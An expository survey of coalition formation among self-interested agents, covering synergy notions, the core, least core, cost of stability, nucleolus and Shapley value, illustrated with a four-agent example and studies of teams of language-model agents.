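# Coalition and team formation among self-interested agents: synergy, team size and the incentive to cooperate

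## Coalitions, teams and self-interested agents

Coalition formation is the process by which agents with their own interests form groups that act together. Economists study it in many settings, and *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) gives cartels, lobbies, customs unions and political parties as examples. Computer scientists study it in systems of robots, web services and electronic marketplaces, where programs can do better by pooling their resources. The mathematics comes from game theory, the study of situations in which the outcome depends on the choices of several decision makers, each with its own objectives.

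Everyday examples include researchers at different universities who write a paper that none of them could have written alone, and shoppers who pool their money to buy a large pack that costs less per gram. A newer example involves software agents that belong to different companies. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard, an AI agent can publish an "agent card" listing its abilities and how to reach it, and another company's agent can read the card and hand over a task. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), and it is already used in supply chains and financial services. The standard helps agents find each other, but their owners still have to settle who earns what from the joint job.

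### Agents, coalitions and what they produce

An agent is anything that makes its own choices and prefers some outcomes to others, such as a person, a firm, a government or a program. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework* assumes that each agent acts autonomously on its own information, that the outcome can depend on what all of them do, and that each has its own utility, a number that measures how much it likes an outcome. A self-interested agent chooses whatever gives it the highest utility. It can still care about others, because its utility can rise when something good happens to them, but it will not accept a lower utility merely because the group would gain.

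Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings point out in *Computational Coalition Formation* that if all the agents share the same goals, it is enough to find the best way of splitting them into teams. With self-interested agents, the gains must also be divided so that each one has a reason to take part.

A coalition is any group of agents that could act together, including a single agent. A team is a coalition that has formed and works jointly. Most coalitions never become teams, but they still affect bargaining. If two agents could earn 30 by leaving together, they can bargain for at least 30 between them, even if they never leave. Among four agents there are fifteen coalitions (four singles, six pairs, four trios and the group of all four), and among n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1. The coalition of all the agents is called the grand coalition.

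The coalition value, written v(S), is the total that the members of a coalition S can produce on their own. The function v, called the characteristic function, assigns a number to every possible coalition, with zero for the empty one. Elkind and her co-authors illustrate it with a parliament of 101 members that has to allocate $1 billion by majority vote. The four parties hold 40, 30, 22 and 9 seats. Any two of the three larger parties form a majority, so v(S) is $1 billion for each such pair. It is zero for any party alone and for the smallest party paired with any other. The party with nine seats therefore adds nothing to any coalition, despite its share of the seats.

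The same notation works for AI agents. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) treats language models as players with preferences over their partners, and defines a coalition's value from its members' benchmark scores.

The value v(S) records what a group can achieve, but not what its members actually do. Writing it as a function of S alone also assumes that a team earns the same however outsiders organise themselves. That is reasonable for shoppers with a fixed price list, but doubtful for firms in a market, where a team's earnings depend on the competition it faces.

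A complete outcome consists of a coalition structure and a payoff vector. A coalition structure divides all the agents into teams, with each agent in exactly one. A payoff vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists what each agent receives, where no payoff is negative and the payoffs within each team add up to that team's value. Most writers also want each agent i to get at least v({i}), its value alone, since otherwise it would do better to stay out.

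Elkind and colleagues give an example in which three children pool their savings to buy ice cream. They have $3, $4 and $5, and the shop sells 500 grams for $7, 750 grams for $9 and 1,000 grams for $11. No child can buy anything alone. The child with $3 can get 500 grams with either of the others, the children with $4 and $5 can get 750 grams together, and all three can get 1,000. If the grand coalition forms, possible payoff vectors include (250, 350, 400) and (0, 500, 500). The definition of a payoff vector does not determine which of these is fair or which the children would accept.

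### Value that members can share out, and value they cannot

Game theorists say that utility is transferable when the members of a coalition can divide its total payoff in any way they like, as they can with money or ice cream. A model then needs only one number for each coalition. When researchers write a paper together, each is rewarded by his or her own university, perhaps with credit towards promotion or an internal prize, and can pass none of this to the others except a cash bonus. A model of such a team needs a separate payoff for each member under each thing the team might do.

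Whether agents can pay each other changes what a team will agree on. Suppose two agents can choose between a plan that pays them 5 and 1 and a plan that pays them 2 and 7. If they cannot make payments to each other, they disagree, and comparing the totals does not resolve the disagreement. If they can make payments, both will want the second plan, which produces 9 in total instead of 6. The second agent pays the first 4, and they end up with 6 and 3, which is better for both than 5 and 1.

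Transferable utility is an idealisation even where cash is available, since the same sum can mean much more to a poor partner than to a rich one. Most of the theory assumes it anyway, because it leaves the members of a team with only their shares to disagree about. The numbers that follow are totals that the members can divide freely.

### Forming a team and enforcing its agreement

The three questions about coalitions are which teams form, how the members divide what they produce, and whether each member does its part after joining. In *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, Airiau splits coalition formation into choosing the members and sharing the reward, and adds that in general these two problems cannot be solved separately. This is because the team an agent will join depends on what it expects to receive, and what a team can give its members depends on who has joined.

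The usual model of coalitions assumes that members will do their part. In *Coalitional games with transferable utility*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir assume that every set of players can make a binding agreement that yields them a certain profit. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Wooldridge define cooperative game theory by the possibility of binding agreements among self-interested agents. Non-cooperative game theory drops this assumption, so an agreement holds only if each party would choose to keep it for the sake of its own payoff, unless the rules of the game provide for contracts.

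The names "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" game theory suggest that players are friendly in one and hostile in the other, and van Damme (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, calls the terminology misleading for that reason. Players in both theories pursue their own utility, but the cooperative theory also allows them to negotiate, form coalitions and pay each other, and assumes that an outside mechanism enforces their deals at no cost.

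The prisoners' dilemma is a standard example of how the two theories differ. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Without a contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1. In terms of coalition values, v is 1 for each player alone, since a lone player can guarantee 1 by defecting, and 6 for a pair with a binding contract. Because this description assumes that the contract holds, it leaves out the problem of getting the players to cooperate, and the only remaining question is how they share the 6.

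John Nash distinguished cooperative from non-cooperative games in his 1950 doctoral thesis. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, had argued that with more than two players the choice of allies becomes crucial and that payments between allies hold alliances together, so they took enforcement for granted. Nash thought the non-cooperative model was more fundamental because negotiations can always be included as moves in the game. Van Damme agrees but notes that such a model may become too complicated to give any insight.

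Enforcement is also easy to confuse with formation, and Ray and Vohra separate them with the example of a cartel. Several firms that share a market consider charging the monopoly price together and splitting the customers. The problem of enforcement arises after they agree, when each firm might still gain by breaking the deal and the threat of punishment by the others may or may not be enough to prevent it. The problem of formation arises while they are still negotiating, even if everybody knows that any deal will hold. A firm may consider staying out, and to judge whether that would be profitable, it has to predict what the rest will do, for instance whether they will form a smaller cartel without it and leave the market with two sellers. The firms are as self-interested in formation as in enforcement, so a coalition that cooperates once it exists need not have been formed cooperatively.

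Ray and Vohra assume that agreements can be enforced and study only how coalitions form. That is a sensible scope for a survey, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong in real teams. A court can order a partner to pay what the contract says more easily than it can order a partner to think carefully or hand over its best ideas. Where nobody can observe or enforce effort, a member may be tempted to take its share and let the others do the work, which economists call free riding. So agents may never agree to form a worthwhile team, or they may form it and then produce less than v(S).

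### Four identical agents

A small example with made-up numbers and four identical agents shows the problem. One agent working alone produces 10, a team of two produces 30, a team of three produces 60, and all four together produce 76, perhaps in thousands of dollars a month. Because the agents are identical, a team's output depends only on its size, so v(3) = 60 means that any three of them produce 60.

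The value per member is 10, 15, 20 and 19 for teams of one, two, three and four agents, so it peaks at three. The second agent adds 20 to the team's total value and the third adds 30. The fourth adds 16, which is more than the 10 it produces alone but less than the trio's average of 20, so it lowers the average.

The fifteen possible coalition structures fall into five patterns because the agents are interchangeable. The last column assumes equal sharing, meaning that every member of a team gets the same share of the team's product.

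| Coalition structure | Total product | Payoffs under equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents alone | 40 | 10 each |
| One pair, two alone | 50 | 15 in the pair, 10 alone |
| Two pairs | 60 | 15 each |
| A trio, one alone | 70 | 20 in the trio, 10 alone |
| All four together | 76 | 19 each |

Someone who cared only about total output would put all four agents in one team, which produces 76, compared with 70 for a team of three plus one agent alone and 60 for two pairs. The example has synergy in the loose, everyday sense that the agents produce more in one team than in any other arrangement.

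Each member of a trio, however, gets 20 and would get only 19 if the fourth agent joined. The fourth would gain 9 and the other three would lose 1 each, so the group as a whole would be 6 better off. Under equal sharing, three self-interested agents will still exclude the fourth. A binding agreement would resolve a prisoners' dilemma, but it would not help here because the three would decline to sign.

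With an unequal split, the extra 6 could in principle win the trio's consent. If each of the three gets 21 and the fourth gets 13, the total is 76 and all four do better than they would as a trio and one alone. But the fourth agent contributes exactly as much as the others and would get 8 less than each of them. It has good reason to seek a better offer, and two of the other three might be willing to make one.

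## What synergy means

The running example has synergy in the everyday sense, but the word covers several properties, and a team can have one without the others. Superadditivity, rising value per head and convexity describe the coalition values v(S), while complementarity describes how members' efforts combine within the team.

### Superadditivity, value per head and convexity

A game is superadditive if merging two coalitions with no members in common never reduces their total value, so v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any such coalitions S and T. Elkind and colleagues point out that agents in such a game have no compelling reason to split into several teams. A game is superadditive whenever a merged group can carry on as two separate ones without loss, but it may not be if merging itself creates burdens, such as meetings or a crowded workshop.

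Value per head is v(S) divided by the number of members, which is also each member's payoff under equal sharing.

A game is convex if an agent adds at least as much by joining a larger coalition as by joining a smaller one inside it. The core of a game is the set of divisions of value under which no coalition could do better by leaving. According to RAND's *Cores of Convex Games*, convex games have large cores.

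Elkind and colleagues call a game convex if v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any two coalitions S and T, overlapping or not. It follows that a newcomer adds at least as much value to a coalition as to any smaller coalition within it. To see this, let S be the larger coalition and T the smaller one plus the newcomer. Then S ∪ T is the larger coalition plus the newcomer, S ∩ T is the smaller coalition, and rearranging the inequality gives the result. Every convex game is also superadditive, because when S and T have no member in common, their overlap is empty and worth zero, and the inequality becomes v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

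For identical agents, let f(n) be the value of a team of n, with f(0) = 0, so the gain from the nth member is f(n) − f(n − 1). Requiring value per head, f(n)/n, to rise with n is a stronger condition than superadditivity and a weaker one than convexity.

Convexity implies that value per head never falls as the team grows. The value f(n) is the sum of the first n gains, so f(n)/n is their average. In a convex game each gain is at least as large as the one before, so the next gain is at least as large as the average so far and cannot lower it.

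If value per head, f(n)/n, never falls as a team grows, the game is superadditive. When teams of s and t agents merge, value per head is at least what it was in either team, so f(s) ≤ s · f(s + t)/(s + t) and f(t) ≤ t · f(s + t)/(s + t). Adding the two inequalities gives f(s) + f(t) ≤ f(s + t).

*Some Function Classes Related to the Class of Convex Functions* (Bruckner and Ostrow, 1962) proves the same chain of implications for continuous functions and gives counterexamples showing that none of them can be reversed. The running example also gives counterexamples if we keep the values 10, 30 and 60 for teams of one, two and three and vary the value of the full team.

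| Value of all four | Gain from the fourth | Value per head | Superadditive? | Value per head rising throughout? | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 16 | 19 | Yes | No | No |
| 84 | 24 | 21 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 | 40 | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For superadditivity, the full team must produce at least 70, the total for a trio and a lone agent working separately. It must produce at least 80 to match the trio's value per head of 20, and at least 90 for convexity, because the fourth agent must add at least the 30 that the third added. The original value of 76 meets only the first requirement. At 84, value per head still rises, but the game is not convex because the agents add 10, 20, 30 and 24 in turn.

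If the four-agent coalition is worth 100, the running example passes all three tests. This is its convex variant. Under equal sharing, the trio would welcome the fourth agent, since each member's share would rise from 20 to 25.

Convexity implies rising value per head only when the agents are identical. Suppose one agent produces 10 alone, another produces nothing alone, and together they produce 10. This game is convex because each agent adds the same amount no matter who is already there, yet value per head falls from 10 to 5 when the second agent joins the first. When agents differ, a fall in value per head may only reflect who joined.

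### Complementarity of effort

Efforts are complementary if one member's contribution is worth more when others contribute too. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, study contracts for teams whose output depends on each member's effort. One of their production functions is

Y = Σ kᵢaᵢ + ½ Σ Gᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

where aᵢ is agent i's effort, kᵢ is its standalone productivity, and Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly the efforts of i and j reinforce each other. If Gᵢⱼ is positive, an extra unit of effort from i produces more when j works harder. In calculus terms, the cross-partial derivative of output with respect to the two efforts is positive. If it is negative, the efforts are substitutes, and each is worth less when the other is high.

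A table of coalition values does not show whether members' efforts are complementary, because it lists only what teams produce when every member works. The pair in the running example produces 30 and a lone agent produces 10. Let each member's effort run from 0 (idle) to 1 (full effort). The following rules for the pair's output all fit those two numbers.

| Output of the pair | Both work | One works, one idles | Efforts are |
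|---|---|---|---|
| 10a₁ + 10a₂ + 10a₁a₂ | 30 | 10 | Complements |
| 15a₁ + 15a₂ | 30 | 15 | Independent |
| 30(a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂) | 30 | 30 | Substitutes |

The value 10 in the original table is for an agent working alone, and it may differ from the value of a pair in which only one partner works. In the bottom row, for example, two agents might qualify for a contract that is closed to individuals, even though one of them could do all the work. All three pairs are equally superadditive, but an idle partner reduces the team's value by 20, 15 or nothing, which affects whether self-interested members choose to work.

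Papers use these terms differently. *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production* (2024) calls two efforts "perfect substitutes" when their outputs add up, although by the cross-partial test such efforts are neither complements nor substitutes. In its extreme example of complements, output is zero if any one agent makes no effort.

Research on AI teams also defines synergy in terms of accuracy. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a team has weak synergy if it is at least as accurate as its average member, and strong synergy if its accuracy at least matches the share of questions that one or more members answer correctly. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, four models averaged 67.3% and their teams scored 76.0% or 83.0%, depending on the set-up. At least one of the four models was right on 88.8% of the questions, so the teams had only weak synergy.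 A team with weak synergy can still be less accurate than its best member.

### Synergy between particular agents

Real agents differ, and some work well only with certain partners. Liemhetcharat and Veloso (2012), in *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, represent this with a synergy graph. Each agent is a node, and the fewer steps on the shortest path between two agents, the more compatible they are. An agent's performance varies from one occasion to the next, so the graph represents its capability as a normal distribution, with a separate one for each part of a task.

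A pair's score is the sum of the two agents' capabilities multiplied by a weight that shrinks with the distance between them, such as 1/d for agents d steps apart. A larger team's score is the average over all its pairs.

In one example, two neighbouring agents have an average capability of 5 each, so as a pair they score 10. A third candidate has capability 23 but is four steps from both. Each of its pairings scores (5 + 23)/4 = 7, and the trio scores the average of its three pairs, (10 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8, which is less than the original pair. Another candidate has a lower capability of 20 but is next to both, so its pairings score 25 each and the trio scores 20, twice as much as the original pair.

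Because a team's score is an average, a newcomer raises it only if its pairings with the members score higher, on average, than the members' pairings with each other. Four identical agents, all neighbours, would score the same as any two of them. The graph therefore describes synergy from compatibility but not from size, so it could not produce the values 10, 30, 60 and 76. It also implies that two agents who each work well with a third must be fairly compatible with each other, since they are at most two steps apart. This may not hold for people, since two friends of the same person can dislike each other.

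Liemhetcharat and Veloso's algorithm learns the graph from the results of small teams. It starts with a random graph. For a given graph, a team's expected score is a weighted sum of its members' capabilities, so the algorithm can estimate those capabilities from the observed results with a least-squares fit. It then adds or removes an edge, fits the capabilities again, and calculates how probable the observed results are under the new graph. The search uses simulated annealing, which usually keeps changes that improve the fit and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck, though less often as the search goes on.

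Liemhetcharat and Veloso first tested the learning algorithm on simulated agents whose results came from a hidden synergy graph. They gave the algorithm results only for pairs and trios, but the learned graphs also predicted the results of teams of four or more. They then used the learned graphs to pick five agents out of six to ten, and scored each choice from 0 for the worst possible team to 100 for the best. The average score was above 99.8 when the task was undivided, but fell to about 90, with wide variation, when it had five sub-tasks.

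These tests show that the method can recover a synergy graph where one exists. A harder test used simulated robots whose actions succeeded with fixed probabilities, so the results did not come from a synergy graph. The chosen teams averaged between 93 and 97, against 59 to 64 for ASyMTRe, an established method of forming robot teams, even though ASyMTRe had access to the probabilities. The comparison somewhat favours the synergy graph, because ASyMTRe was also designed to plan the robots' actions, and for a fixed number of outputs. In later work, described in CMU Robotics Institute's *PhD Thesis Defense*, Liemhetcharat also tried synergy graphs on real robots, including humanoids and Lego machines. *Team Formation with Learning Agents that Improve Coordination*, by Liemhetcharat and Veloso, extends the problem to pairs that get better at working together with practice.

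In *Learning the Value of Teamwork to Form Efficient Teams*, Beal, Changder and colleagues (2020) studied teamwork among human football players, using data from the 2018 World Cup. They counted how often players, alone or in pairs, took part in chains of passes that ended in events such as a goal or a lost ball. Their model predicted team performance up to 46% better than models that ignored interactions between players. They assumed that players are not selfish, so the model identifies teams that would do well but doesn't predict whether the members would agree to join.

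### Similar partners or different ones

Compatible partners may be alike or different, depending on the task. *Online Team Formation under Different Synergies* (Eichhorn, Banerjee and Kempe, 2022) studies pairs of agents of two types, 0 and 1, under four rules. EQ rewards a pair of the same type, and XOR rewards a pair of different types. If type 1 means high skill, OR requires at least one skilled member and AND requires two. With four agents of each type, the number of successful pairs depends on the matching as follows.

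| Rule | Like paired with like | Each 0 paired with a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EQ | 4 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 4 |
| OR | 2 | 4 |
| AND | 2 | 0 |

Suppose two agents of type 0 and two of type 1 are to be split into pairs. They can form two mixed pairs, or one pair of 0s and one pair of 1s. Mixing produces more total value if a mixed pair is worth more than the average of the two same-type pairs, and less if it is worth less than that average.

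In *The Geometry of Dialogue*, Furuya and Kitagawa (2025) had every pair of ten language models hold a conversation and measured how close the replies were in meaning. They then linked the closest pairs and used a standard algorithm to find clusters of similar models. When the conversations were about mathematics, one cluster scored 56.7% on mathematics questions by majority vote, compared with an average of 48.2% for random teams of three and 56.9% for a hand-picked team of general mathematics specialists. But the best single model scored 56.1% by voting over ten of its own answers, and across all subjects it beat every cluster. Much of the gain over random teams may therefore come from leaving out weak models.

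*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) addresses the concern that the most accurate models tend to fail on the same questions. Its method picks three models out of eleven based on their accuracy, how much their mistakes differ, and how differently they spread their confidence over the possible answers. These teams scored 75.52% across seven benchmarks, against 74.72% for teams picked on accuracy alone and about 71.9% for random ones. Most of the gain over random teams came from choosing accurate models, and choosing models that differ added a smaller amount.

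Synergy also depends on how a team combines its answers. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a diverse team did far better than a uniform one when a judge picked the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting. The OR and AND rules may explain this. If the judge can recognise a good answer, only one member has to find it, whereas a vote needs several members to be right. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), specialised roles improved results only when the agents were also aligned on a shared goal.

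### What works against synergy as teams grow

In the running example, the third agent adds 30 and the fourth adds only 16. The fourth may take up the others' time, get in their way or bring skills that the team already has.

Coordination cost grows quickly because the number of pairs does. Four agents form 6 pairs and eight form 28. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, model this with the universal scalability law, which comes from parallel computing:

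C(n) = n / (1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1))

Here C(n) is the output of n agents relative to one, α measures competition for shared resources, and β measures the overhead of keeping everyone coordinated. If β is zero, output levels off as n grows. If β is positive, output peaks near n = √((1 − α)/β) and then falls. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.015, the peak is at eight agents, who produce about 3.8 times as much as one, and sixteen agents produce no more than four do. If α and β are both zero or positive, value per head never rises with n, so the law in this form describes only the losses that come with size. A team like the trio in the example must have some gain from working together that outweighs those losses.

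Crowding is a physical form of the same problem. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (2023) simulated robots pushing objects to a target, with 1,000 runs for each team size from one to twenty. Performance was best with about six robots. From ten upwards, the runs split into two groups: some succeeded and others got stuck in a traffic jam. Using the average as v(S) would hide this split, because it describes neither group.

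Duplicated skills limit a team even when coordination takes no effort. Suppose each member answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the team goes by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, three members are right 64.8% of the time and five are right 68.3% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the team is right 60% of the time at any size. In teams of language models, mixing model families helps reduce shared mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixed teams were equivalent to a larger number of independent agents than uniform teams of the same size.

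## Dividing what a team produces

The four agents in the running example produce the most, 76, when they all work together, but however they share it, some of them can do better by leaving. Suppose three of them take 20 each, as they would in a trio, and the fourth takes the remaining 16. The fourth agent can then propose a new trio to two of the others. A trio produces 60, which is 4 more than the 20 + 20 + 16 = 56 these three currently receive. If the fourth agent takes 18 and its two partners take 21 each, all three are better off. The agent they leave behind falls from 20 to 10.

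Game theorists say that a coalition blocks a division if its members receive less in total than they could produce on their own.

### The core

Write N for the grand coalition and x(S) for the total that the members of S receive. A division x is in the core, so that no coalition blocks it, if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called such outcomes "final settlements" in 1881. Donald Gillies rediscovered it for game theory in 1959.

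In the example of the children who pool their money for ice cream, the core contains many divisions. The child with $3 and either of the others must together get at least 500 grams, and the children with $4 and $5 must together get at least 750. Both of the earlier divisions, (250, 350, 400) and (0, 500, 500), meet these conditions. An equal split is not in the core, because the children with $4 and $5 would together get about 667 grams and could buy 750 without the third child.

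In the running example, every trio must get at least 60. There are four trios and each agent belongs to three of them, so adding the four conditions counts every agent's payoff three times. This gives 3 · x(N) ≥ 240, or x(N) ≥ 80. The team has only 76, so the core is empty. This holds for unequal divisions too, so side payments cannot solve the problem. Splitting into smaller teams does not help either. If a trio forms and gives its members 20 each, the agent outside earns 10 and can tempt two of them into a new trio.

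If all four agents together produce 100 instead of 76, the core is not empty. If each agent gets 25, every trio gets 75 and every pair gets 50, which is more than those teams could produce on their own. When the agents are identical, swapping their names in any core division gives another core division. The average of all these divisions, which is the equal split, is also in the core. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when no smaller team produces more per agent than the full team. This condition holds when the full team produces 84, even though that game is not convex.

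### When the core is non-empty

Agents usually differ, and then the test needs more than value per head. The general condition is the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva published in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, published four years later. Give each coalition S a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, so that for every agent the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if

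Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every such set of weights. Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as shares of time. Each coalition works together for a fraction w(S) of the week, and every agent fills its week exactly. The core is non-empty if no timetable of this kind produces more than the grand coalition does by working together all week. In the running example, each of the four trios can work for a third of the time, which produces 4 × ⅓ × 60 = 80.

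A non-empty core rules out a better timetable. If x is in the core, then Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ Σ w(S) x(S). On the right-hand side, the weights on each agent's payoff add up to 1, so the sum equals x(N), which is v(N). The converse follows from linear programming duality, by which the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition equals the output of the best timetable.

Airiau gives an example in which the core is barely non-empty. Agents A and B can produce 90 together, A and C can produce 80, B and C can produce 70, and all three can produce 120. If each pair works for half the time, the pairs also produce 45 + 40 + 35 = 120. The core then contains only one division, (50, 40, 30), and it would be empty if the three agents together produced any less.

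Convex games always have a non-empty core, and the proof, as Elkind and colleagues present it, also shows how to find a division in it. The agents join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what it adds on arrival. In the convex variant of the running example, these payments are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each member of a coalition is paid what it added to everyone who arrived before it. In a convex game, that is at least as much as it would have added to just the earlier arrivals who belong to the coalition. These latter amounts add up to the coalition's value, so its members together receive at least what they could produce alone. When all four agents produce only 76, the same procedure pays 10, 20, 30 and 16, and the first, second and fourth agents get 46 between them when they could produce 60.

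In a convex game, giving each agent the value it adds when it joins produces a division in the core, whatever the order of joining. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders. It is also in the core, because an average of divisions that satisfy the core's conditions satisfies them too. Shapley's *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) showed that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points.

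### Coming close to the core

When the core is empty, some divisions are still closer to stable than others. A division is in the ε-core if every coalition S receives at least v(S) − ε. The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which at least one division qualifies.

In the running example, this ε is 3. Each agent belongs to three of the four trios, so the trios' payoffs always add up to 3 × 76 = 228, an average of 57. At least one trio must therefore fall short of its 60 by 3 or more. Paying each agent 19 leaves every trio exactly 3 short, and any other division leaves some trio further short. The full team could hold together at 19 each if leaving cost a breakaway group at least 3, for example in legal fees or lost time. Airiau distinguishes a fixed cost for the whole group, as here, from a cost for each member who leaves. A cost of 1 per member would be enough, since a trio has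 only 3 to gain.

Someone outside the team could also pay it to stay together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment, conditional on the grand coalition staying together, that makes the core non-empty. In the running example this payment is 4, which gives the team 80 to share. Each agent then gets 20, and no trio can do better by leaving. The full team produces 6 more than a trio and a lone agent, so a sponsor who values that extra output at its full price would be willing to pay 4.

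The subsidy can be much larger relative to what the team produces. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n agents it never exceeds (√n − 1) times v(N), and that it can come close to this bound when n is large. A small case of their construction has seven agents and seven committees of three. Any two committees share exactly one member, and each agent sits on three committees. A coalition produces 1 if it contains a complete committee and 0 otherwise. Two coalitions with no shared members cannot both contain a committee, so the game is superadditive. Each committee must receive at least 1 to stay. Adding up the payments to all seven committees counts each agent three times, so the total paid to the agents must be at least 7/3. The seven agents together produce only 1, so an outsider would have to add at least 4/3.

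An outside subsidy of v(N) is always enough to keep identical agents together in a superadditive game, because it allows each agent to be paid twice its equal share of v(N), and no coalition can then gain by leaving. For example, if a coalition contains between a third and a half of the agents, the whole group has room for two coalitions of that size. By superadditivity, the coalition produces at most half of v(N) on its own, while double shares give it at least two thirds of v(N). The same reasoning works for coalitions of other sizes.

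The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, goes further than the least core by selecting a single division. The shortfall of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S). To find the nucleolus, we start with the divisions that pay each agent at least what it could earn alone and keep those whose largest shortfall is smallest. Among these, we keep the ones whose second-largest shortfall is smallest, and continue until one division remains. Peters (2015), in *The Nucleolus*, notes that this division is in the core whenever the core is non-empty. In the running example, the nucleolus pays each agent 19, and a trio can still block that division.

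For the ice cream, the nucleolus gives about 167 grams to the child with $3 and 417 to each of the others. Each pair then gets about 83 grams more than it could buy without the third child, and no other division gives every pair as large a margin.

Under the nucleolus, an agent's payoff can fall when the grand coalition becomes more productive and every other coalition stays the same. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) cites an example of this by Nimrod Megiddo. An agent in this position would have a reason to hope that the team does worse.

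### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, pays each agent its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. For agent i in a group of n,

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the other members of S arrive first and agent i comes next.

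In the running example, each agent arrives first, second, third and fourth equally often, so its Shapley value is (10 + 20 + 30 + 16)/4 = 19. For identical agents, the Shapley value always matches equal sharing, so the trio has the same reason to break away.

Shapley did not start from marginal contributions. He looked for a rule with these properties and proved that only one rule has them all:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N).
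- Symmetry: two agents who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- Null player: an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same agents take part in two games, each one's payoff in the two games combined is the sum of its payoffs in each.

The proof breaks a game down into simple pieces. In each piece, one group produces a fixed amount, which can be negative, if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The null-player property gives outsiders nothing, and symmetry and efficiency split the amount equally within the group. By additivity, each player's share of the original game is the sum of their shares in the pieces.

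For example, suppose a task worth 60 needs a reviewer and either of two coders. One piece worth 60 belongs to the reviewer and the first coder, and another worth 60 belongs to the reviewer and the second. When all three are present, these pieces count the task twice, so a third piece worth −60 belongs to the three together. Splitting each piece equally among its members gives the reviewer 30 + 30 − 20 = 40 and each coder 30 − 20 = 10.

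Counting the orders in which the agents can arrive gives the same result. The reviewer adds 60 in the two-thirds of orders where it doesn't arrive first. Each coder adds 60 only in the one order out of six where the reviewer arrives first and that coder arrives second.

### Two answers for the reviewer and the coders

The core of this game contains only one division, which gives the reviewer 60 and the coders nothing. If the first coder received any positive amount, the reviewer and the second coder would have less than 60 between them and could get more by working without the first.

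Serrano treats the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a recommendation, but warns that this distinction may oversimplify. The core describes what happens if the coders compete. The Shapley value gives the reviewer 40 and each coder 10, even though one coder could do all the coding. The reviewer and one coder can therefore drop the other coder and share its 10. The dropped coder can then offer to work for less than the one they kept, and the coders can keep undercutting each other until the price of coding reaches zero.

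A payoff of zero is hard to defend as a measure of contribution, though, because the task needs a coder and each coder would be indispensable if the other were away. A coder who expects nothing also has little reason to learn the job or turn up. The 10 can be seen as payment for being available, and someone who wants two coders on hand next month may be glad to pay it.

The core can also be very sensitive to small changes. With ten reviewers, ten coders and plenty of tasks, any split of the 60 is in the core as long as every pair uses the same one. If an eleventh coder appears, all the coders get zero. Competition may push the coders' share down, but it would be surprising if one extra person pushed it to zero.

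When the core is empty, it gives no prediction, whereas the Shapley value always exists. In the parliament example, the core is empty because any two of the three larger parties can win. Elkind and colleagues note that the parties with 40, 30 and 22 seats each have a Shapley value of one third. The party with nine seats gets nothing.

### Objections to the axioms

Serrano says that additivity has the least normative content of the axioms, since it mainly makes the solution simple to compute. It is not obvious why an agent's fair share of a combined project should equal the sum of its fair shares of the parts.

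Young shows that the Shapley value can be derived without the additivity axiom. He replaces additivity and the null-player property with strong monotonicity, which requires that an agent's payoff not fall if its marginal contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises from one game to another. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this condition. The proof uses only one consequence of the condition, that an agent's payoff depends only on its own marginal contributions. Young's argument is better than the one from additivity, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that people's needs or past sacrifices should also count.

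Bargaining provides a different defence of the Shapley value. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen agent proposes a division. If everyone accepts, the bargaining ends. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer has to leave with nothing while the others continue. In the only equilibrium in which strategies do not depend on past rounds, the agents' average payoffs equal their Shapley values.

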